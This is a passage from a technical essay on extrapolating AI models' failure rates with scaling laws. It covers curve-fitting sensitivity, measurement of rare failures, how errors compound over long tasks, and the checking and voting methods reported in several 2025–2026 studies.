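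Even a perfect measurement of one family's slope would also be a poor forecast for a family from another developer. The five slopes in Wu and Wei's probe study have a standard deviation of 0.12, whereas the interval for Qwen2.5's slope was only about 0.01 either side of the estimate.

### Refitting the Pythia values

Schaeffer and colleagues' repeated-sampling exponents for seven Pythia models show how much these choices matter. The projections below are new calculations from those values and do not appear in the paper. The target is b = 2, which corresponds to a failure decay rate α of 3, the threshold for Zhan and colleagues' Autonomous level.

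The first fit is a straight line of log b against log N, using base-10 logarithms and the sizes in the models' names. The average of log N is 9.00, the average of log b is −0.525, and the least-squares slope is 0.1015. For b to reach 2, log b has to rise by 0.826 from its average, to 0.301. On this line, N has to grow by 0.826/0.1015 = 8.13 powers of ten, to about 10^17.1 parameters.

Two other curves are just as reasonable. One is a straight line in log(b + 1), which is log α, the quantity Zhan and colleagues plot. The other is a straight line in b itself against log N.

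| Quantity fitted against log N | R² | Size at which b = 2 | 95% interval | Without the 70M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log b | 0.82 | 10^17.1 | 10^14.3 to 10^26.5 | 10^21.3 |
| log(b + 1) | 0.87 | 10^25.3 | 10^20.4 to 10^37.9 | 10^31.6 |
| b | 0.89 | 10^34.8 | 10^27.3 to 10^52.6 | 10^43.9 |

The three answers differ by a factor of more than 10^17. R² gives no basis for choosing between them, because its three values are so close and each measures scatter on a different vertical scale. The second answer is close to Zhan and colleagues' 10^26 for general text, and its slope of 0.022 is close to the 0.02 used earlier to illustrate their projection. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the two studies used different models, tasks and ways of counting failures.

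Each interval covers all the sizes at which the 95% band around that line includes b = 2. The intervals are lopsided because calculating the size involves dividing by the slope, so a slightly flatter line adds more powers of ten than a slightly steeper one removes. They assume that the chosen curve is correct and that the only errors are independent scatter around it. All seven values of b come from the same 128 problems, so they share errors that the intervals don't include.

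#### Leaving out one model

A leave-one-out test repeats the fit without each model in turn. For the line in log b, dropping any model except the smallest, the 70M model, gives an answer between 10^16.2 and 10^17.2. Dropping the 70M model gives 10^21.3. It has so much influence because it is at the end of the range and its b of 0.194 is far below the next value, 0.280.

Without it, R² rises to 0.98 and the interval narrows to between 10^19.2 and 10^24.6, which excludes the original answer of 10^17.1. One good reason to leave it out is that it left so many problems unsolved that its b may not describe the tail. But that argument is easier to make after seeing how much the fit improves, and someone who wanted a smaller forecast could argue for keeping all the data.

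The answer also depends on the definition of size. Leaving embedding parameters out of the count, as Biderman and colleagues recommend, raises the seven-model estimate from about 1.3 × 10^17 to about 2 × 10^18.

#### Predicting the largest model

Predicting a model left out of the fit is a harder test than R². When fitted to the four smallest models, up to 1 billion parameters, the three curves predict b values of 0.49, 0.44 and 0.43 for the 12B model, in the order of the table. The measured value is 0.370, so all three predictions are too high.

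When fitted to the four models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the same curves predict 0.370, 0.366 and 0.365 for a model four times larger, all within 1.5% of the measured value. But when fitted to all six models without the 70M one, they reach b = 2 at sizes that differ by more than 22 powers of ten. The accurate predictions are therefore almost no evidence of which curve holds at much larger sizes.

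### Published examples

*Feedback That Backfires* found that small models' tendency to repeat a failed action weakened with size. A line fitted to six models, with an R² of 0.64, reached zero at 37.6 billion parameters, 22 times the size of the largest model tested. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates ranging from 20 to 79 billion. The paper reports the 37.6 billion estimate to argue against relying on it.

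Even the leave-one-out range of 20 to 79 billion parameters is too narrow. Leaving out one model at a time helps identify influential models, but it doesn't produce a confidence interval. With six models and an R² of 0.64, the 95% confidence interval for the slope extends 104% of the estimated slope in either direction, so it includes zero. The same data are consistent with a crossing anywhere above about 4 billion parameters.

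Fits against compute have the same difficulty. In *Ladder Up, Memory Down*, Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues (2025) compared QLoRA and Ladder, two ways of adapting a trained model to a new task with limited memory. For seven models, they fitted test error as a power of training compute plus a floor. To see how much the exponent varies, they used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and refits the curve.

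All seven Ladder intervals include zero. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the exponent is 0.09 with an interval from −0.8 to 1.0, so the data don't show whether more compute reduces errors or increases them. Two of the QLoRA intervals also extend below zero, and a third starts at zero. For OPT-6.7B, the estimate of 0.22 is outside its own interval of 0.3 to 1.2, which suggests an unstable fit or a mistake in the table.

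Zheng and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to sparse data and conclude that the two methods scale similarly within the uncertainty. But intervals this wide would hide a large difference, and the Ladder exponent is lower for all seven models. In a separate fit of loss, changing the fitting method raised the lower limit for one exponent from 0.10 to 0.21, while the estimate stayed at 0.26.

The bootstrap is also limited when there are few points. Barkeshli and colleagues keep the sizes fixed, randomly flip the sign of each point's distance from the fitted curve, and refit. This can produce at most 128 different data sets with seven sizes, and only eight with three, however many times they repeat it. They also discard refits that fail, which could make an interval too narrow if the most unusual data sets cause the failures.

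### When failures are rare

Good models are the hardest to place on a plot of failure rates because they produce so few failures. If failures are rare and a model fails X times in independent trials, the relative uncertainty of its failure rate is about 1/√X, which is 32% for 10 failures and 10% for 100.

Suppose a small model has a precisely measured failure rate of 4%, and a model with 100 times the parameters fails 10 of 1,000 questions. The estimated exponent β is 0.30, but the 95% interval for the larger model's failure rate is about 0.48% to 1.8%, which allows a β from 0.17 to 0.46. Cutting errors another tenfold could therefore take anywhere from 150 to 850,000 times as many parameters, and this range reflects only the uncertainty from the small number of failures.

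Ordinary least squares gives the ten failures as much weight as a small model's thousands. It also cannot include a model with no failures, because zero has no logarithm, and leaving that model out makes the trend look flatter than it is. Fitting the curve to the failure counts by maximum likelihood avoids both problems.

Test items that share content provide less information than the same number of independent items, so the bootstrap in *Feedback That Backfires* resamples whole tasks, each with all its items. The paper also tests every model on the same failed actions. If each model were tested on its own mistakes, the larger models would face rarer and harder cases, and the plot would mix the effects of size and difficulty.

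#### Measuring "five nines"

At very high reliability, the number of trials becomes enormous. Kim, Gu and colleagues take the example of a failure rate p of 10^(−5), or 99.999% success, measured with a standard error of 10^(−6). The number of trials is roughly

n ≈ p / (standard error)² = 10^(−5) / 10^(−12) = 10^7,

or 10 million. These would produce about 100 failures. Even with no failures at all, it takes a million trials to put the rate below about 5 in a million at 99% confidence.

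*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes a method that needs less computation and relies on failures being concentrated in a few inputs. The researchers turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. A program can calculate the right answer to every version. The model answers each problem several times, and a trial fails if the majority answer is wrong or there is a tie.

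On a template about the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the number of cups in the ratio was 1. In those cases, the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem does not ask for. On another template, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

To find where failures are common, the method draws a batch of problems, identifies the ones the model gets wrong, and makes the names and numbers in them more likely in the next batch. After ten rounds, it mixes the resulting distribution with ordinary random sampling so that no version of a problem becomes too rare. To correct for the uneven sampling, the final estimate weights each failure by the problem's original probability divided by its new one. For example, if a number appears in 10% of ordinary problems but 90% of the selected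 ones, a failure with that number counts as one-ninth of a failure.

The method worked best for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where it gave the same precision with 156 times fewer trials. The next largest reduction was 17-fold, and for a few combinations of model and template there was none. The method works poorly when failures are spread evenly over the problems, as they tend to be for weaker models or when the model answers only once.

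The trials also cost more than their number suggests, because a majority vote over 16 answers counts as one trial. To save money, the researchers drew those answers from a stored set of 16 to 40 per problem. The stored answers could miss rare mistakes, so the true limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures may be higher than the calculated one.

When failures are concentrated in a few difficult inputs, a slope measured at low failure rates depends heavily on how often those inputs appear in the test. Removing the sugar problems that involve one cup of water would cut Qwen's failures on that template by a factor of about seven. At a β of 0.3, a model would need about 700 times the parameters to achieve the same cut.

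### How to report a projection

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out essential details. Its checklist includes the form of the curve, the number and range of model sizes, how the researchers counted parameters, the training data and settings, and the fitting method. For failure rates, a paper should also report the number of trials and failures at each size and whether refusals count as failures.

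Researchers should choose the curves and any reasons for excluding models before they look at the largest sizes. They can then fit the curves to the smaller models and predict the rest. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) does this with four rival laws, fitting them to small training budgets and comparing their errors on larger ones. It resamples the same held-out results for all four, so no law benefits from an easier selection. It also states that its intervals leave out variation between training runs and uncertainty in the fitted laws.

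If several curves predict the held-out models about equally well, the report should give a forecast from each. In the Pythia example, the forecast from all seven models is between 10^14 and 10^53 parameters, a range that covers the intervals for all three curves. With a single figure of 10^17 or 10^25, readers could not see how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. The report should also include a leave-one-out table and, where possible, a second version of the test, because Lourie and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes in an experiment can completely change the trend.

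A sensible rule of thumb is to extrapolate by no larger a multiple of model size than a held-out test has already confirmed. Some projects have gone further when predicting loss, including Delphi, which made a forecast at 300 times the compute. For Qwen2.5, researchers could fit the sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and predict the 72-billion-parameter model, which is about ten times larger than the largest model in the fit. If the prediction succeeded, a line through all seven sizes would support a forecast up to about 700 billion parameters. The prediction would probably fail on the tasks where the two largest models fell below the trend, and for those tasks the line should stop at 72 billion.

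## Errors over long tasks

A small drop in the failure rate per step can make much longer tasks possible. How much longer depends on whether errors occur at a steady rate, and experiments suggest they often don't.

### From failure rate to task length

Recall that the chance of finishing T steps is (1 − ε)^T if each step fails independently with probability ε and any failure ruins the task. Setting this chance to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives the length that a model completes half the time:

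T = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε.

The approximation holds because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. A model that fails on 1% of steps completes 69 steps half the time, and one that fails on 0.1% completes 693.

Over 1,000 steps, cutting the failure rate per step from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would move the score from 99.9% to 99.99%, which most benchmarks could not detect.

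The more reliable a model must be, the shorter the tasks it can complete. A model that fails on 0.1% of steps can complete 693 steps half the time, but only 105 steps with 90% reliability and 10 steps with 99%.

### Task length and model size

If the failure rate ε is proportional to N^(−β), where N is the parameter count, the task length that a model completes half the time grows as N^β. With β = 0.35, close to the values for the models that reason in pictures, doubling the parameter count increases this length by 27%. The table assumes β = 0.35 and a failure rate of 1% at 1 billion parameters.

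| Parameters | Failure rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1% | 69 |
| 7.2 billion | 0.5% | 138 |
| 52 billion | 0.25% | 277 |
| 380 billion | 0.125% | 554 |

Between the last two rows, accuracy improves by only an eighth of a percentage point, but the model can complete 277 more steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests make progress look slower than it is. But this improvement takes about 330 billion extra parameters, while the first doubling of task length took 6 billion. Small gains in accuracy can be very valuable, even though each one takes far more parameters than the last. Task length grows more slowly than model size whenever β is below 1.

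Size alone cannot explain the recent growth in task length. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the tasks that the best AI agents completed half the time doubled in length about every 207 days, measured by how long people need to do them. If the number of steps is proportional to human time and β is 0.35, parameter counts would have had to grow more than 30-fold a year to produce this growth alone. DeepSeek's largest open model grew only from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters between its V3 and V4 generations.

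### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues measured how model size affects performance on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, without writing out its working. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

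All the models except the two with 4 billion parameters were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models then kept the total correct for many more turns, which a test of single additions would not have shown. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an average failure rate of about 4.5% per turn. Sinha and colleagues did not fit an exponent because they had no more than four model sizes from either family.

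Accuracy also declined from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of mistakes. When the record contained no mistakes, accuracy on turn 100 rose with model size and was nearly perfect in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Adding mistakes to the record made further mistakes more likely, even in those models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It resembles the clusters of false claims that Chakrabarti found in long answers.

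Self-conditioning matters mainly in tasks that allow some mistakes. If a single error ruins the task, the task has failed before that error can lead to others. The chance of a flawless run depends only on how often a model errs when all its earlier steps are correct, and larger models erred less often under that condition.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, and the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, so the ratio was about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

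The success rate often falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. This doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work, because, as Ord points out, a mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same effect. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. It succeeds on 75% of 10-minute tasks and 47% of 100-minute tasks, while a single constant rate that gave 75% at 10 minutes would give about 5% at 100.

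Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves of success rate against task length cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. To observe the failure rate directly, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which each step uses the previous result. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 87% of attempts at the short version and 72% at the long one. In a later experiment, most of this gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens.

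Failures also came faster in the second half of the long problems. If the failure rate were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right on a given problem would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. On average, the measured success rate was 50 percentage points below that square. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed both effects at lengths of 48 and 96 steps. A failure rate measured on short tasks can therefore greatly underestimate the rate on long ones.

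Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar decline on puzzles that require an exact sequence of rearrangements. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. If the failure rate per move were constant, a 78% success rate at 10 moves would imply 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. In the model that Guo and colleagues fitted, the failure rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step.

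#### A rising failure rate and model size

If the failure rate rises during a task, making a model larger lengthens tasks by less. Suppose the rate at step i is g·i, where g is a small constant. Over T steps these rates add up to about g·T²/2, and the chance of success is one half when that sum reaches 0.69. The length completed half the time is therefore

T ≈ √(1.39/g).

If g falls as N^(−β), the length of task a model can complete grows as N^(β/2). This exponent is half what it would be if the error rate stayed constant during a task. With β = 0.35, doubling the parameter count increases the length by 13% instead of 27%, and a tenfold increase in length takes about 500,000 times the parameters instead of 720 times.

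Guo and colleagues found that the length of task four open-weight models could complete half the time grew as N^0.16, where N is the parameter count. That exponent is close to the 0.175 in this example, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because four models are very few and the trend is explained equally well by the number of attention heads, the parts of the network that draw information from earlier text.

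### Agents that use tools

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate fitted the data better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Among the six open models, which had 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, the correlation between reliability per step and the logarithm of size was only 0.36, so size would account for about 13% of the variation. That correlation is not statistically significant with six models, or even with their 24 combinations of model and task.

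In the most agent-like task, a model had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 87% of the time with 8, and 13% of the time with 16. If the failure rate per link were constant, 87% success at 8 links would mean 76% at 16. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 links (33%) than with 4 (7%), but the published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attempts at each length.

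On long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal takes this as evidence that the failure rate rises. But agents in the study rarely recovered from an error, so a single early mistake could make many later steps wrong, and the drop combines old errors with new ones. Measuring the failure rate would require counting only runs that were still correct, as Zhao did.

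Mittal also projects a 42% success rate on 8-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is only about 2%. Averaging over models could produce a figure like 42%, because a few very reliable models would raise the average. In that case, the 42% cannot be predicted from the single value of 0.61.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them, and did 23,392 runs in total.

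| Human time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The longest tasks take people at least 24 times as long as the shortest. If agents had a constant failure rate per minute of human time, a success rate of 76.3% on the shortest tasks would mean less than 1% on the longest. But human time is a poor measure of the number of steps. An agent may need only 4 to 8 actions for documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes, compared with 15 to 25 for a coding task of the same length. A score that includes partial credit for unfinished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

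Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than it would if the failure rate per step were constant. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of the 30-to-120-minute ones. If the longer tasks have four times as many steps, as they assume, the predicted success rate is 33%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted.

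They attribute the faster decline to errors that tend to occur together. At a fixed average failure rate, this clustering makes flawless runs more common. With ten steps and a 10% failure rate per step, about 35% of runs would be flawless if errors were independent. If the same number of errors all fell in one run out of ten, 90% would be flawless.

Success rates did not consistently rise with size among these models either. On the 30-to-120-minute tasks, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters succeeded 62.6% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 37.4% of the time. The two models come from different developers, so differences in training could easily outweigh the effect of size.

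*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors at each step are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It adds that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

### Written reasoning and tools

Letting a model write out its reasoning can increase the length of task it can complete far more than a realistic increase in size would. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add four numbers from the dictionary in one turn without written working. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, added more than 100. At β = 0.35, increasing task length 25-fold through size alone would take about 10,000 times the parameters. GPT-5, the best model tested, handled 2,176 additions in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Written reasoning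 also removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Written reasoning works less well when a model must keep track of an exact arrangement through many changes. On rearrangement puzzles, models that relied on written reasoning scored 17% to 42%, while models that could also run programs scored 76% to 94%. Training a model on solutions of the ideal length raised its score by less than 3 percentage points.

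Changes to an agent's memory have mixed effects. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for important facts, and on the longer tasks it made six of the ten models worse and helped none. Mittal found that shortening the record of earlier steps made success fall faster with task length. Sinha and colleagues found that it helped in the running-total task, where the latest total is all a model needs from the earlier steps.

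### Checking the work in sections

Checking helps most when it happens during the task. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% failure rate, a model completes them all 37% of the time, and a second attempt at the whole task raises the chance of at least one success to 60%. The task could instead be divided into ten sections of 100 steps, with each section checked and redone once if it is wrong. A section fails 9.5% of the time on the first attempt, and both attempts fail 0.9% of the time. All ten sections then succeed with probability 0.991^10, or 91%, for about 10% more work. Lowering the failure rate tenfold would achieve nearly the same result, but would require about 720 times the parameters at β = 0.35.

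This calculation assumes that the check catches every error and that the second attempt is independent of the first. Dividing the task without checking the sections would leave the chance of success at 37%. Code tests and proof checkers can serve as checks, but models check their own work less reliably. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total on each turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but filled its context window sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

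### Voting on single steps

Without a checker, a system can ask a model for the same step several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model that does not write out long reasoning.

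MAKER makes a separate request for each move and supplies only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted, since these are more often wrong. It repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The mirror image is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k, because k more of its votes are wrong. The right answer therefore wins with probability

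1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the failure rate per step to about one in a million. The model would then solve the puzzle about a third of the time, and a lead of four would raise that to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks need few extra votes per step. Lowering the failure rate from 1% to one in 100 million by increasing model size would take about 10^17 times as many parameters at β = 0.35.

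The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the prompt supplies the strategy, every move has one right answer, and the position of the disks contains everything the model needs. A short program could also solve it. Many real tasks, however, require a plan, allow several good next steps, or depend on decisions made much earlier. Even on the running-total task, majority voting improved Gemma 3 12B's results only marginally.

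### Errors that repeated attempts share

Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake on most attempts, and collecting more votes then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when a three-vote lead is required, and less than 2% of the time when a ten-vote lead is required.

A low average failure rate can hide such a step. If a model is always right on 167 steps of a 168-step task and wrong 60% of the time on the other, its average failure rate is 0.36%. If every step had that rate, requiring a three-vote lead would make success almost certain. With all the errors in one step, the system would succeed 23% of the time.

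Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps that a model usually gets wrong in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of n pieces swap places on a line. OpenAI's o4-mini, with voting on each move, solved the puzzle 76% of the time with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and never with n = 13. The puzzle takes only 168 moves at n = 12, far fewer than the million-move Towers of Hanoi. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. The newer GPT-5.2 also got some moves wrong more than half the time, at n = 15.

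MAKER could have failed in the same way. In two test runs on 10,000 of its moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice, which suggested that errors were largely independent. But one move in the full solution took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé have the model predict several moves ahead when its votes disagree. A wrong move may lead to an obvious contradiction later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The system then combines predictions that started from neighbouring positions. The method raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76% at n = 13. It cannot help when all the votes agree on a wrong move, because the system accepts a unanimous answer without looking ahead.

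Different models tended to fail on different moves, so a vote among several models might also help, depending on how independent the models are. In Li's tests of rare facts, models built on the same weights often gave the same wrong answer, and a vote among them could repeat the mistake.
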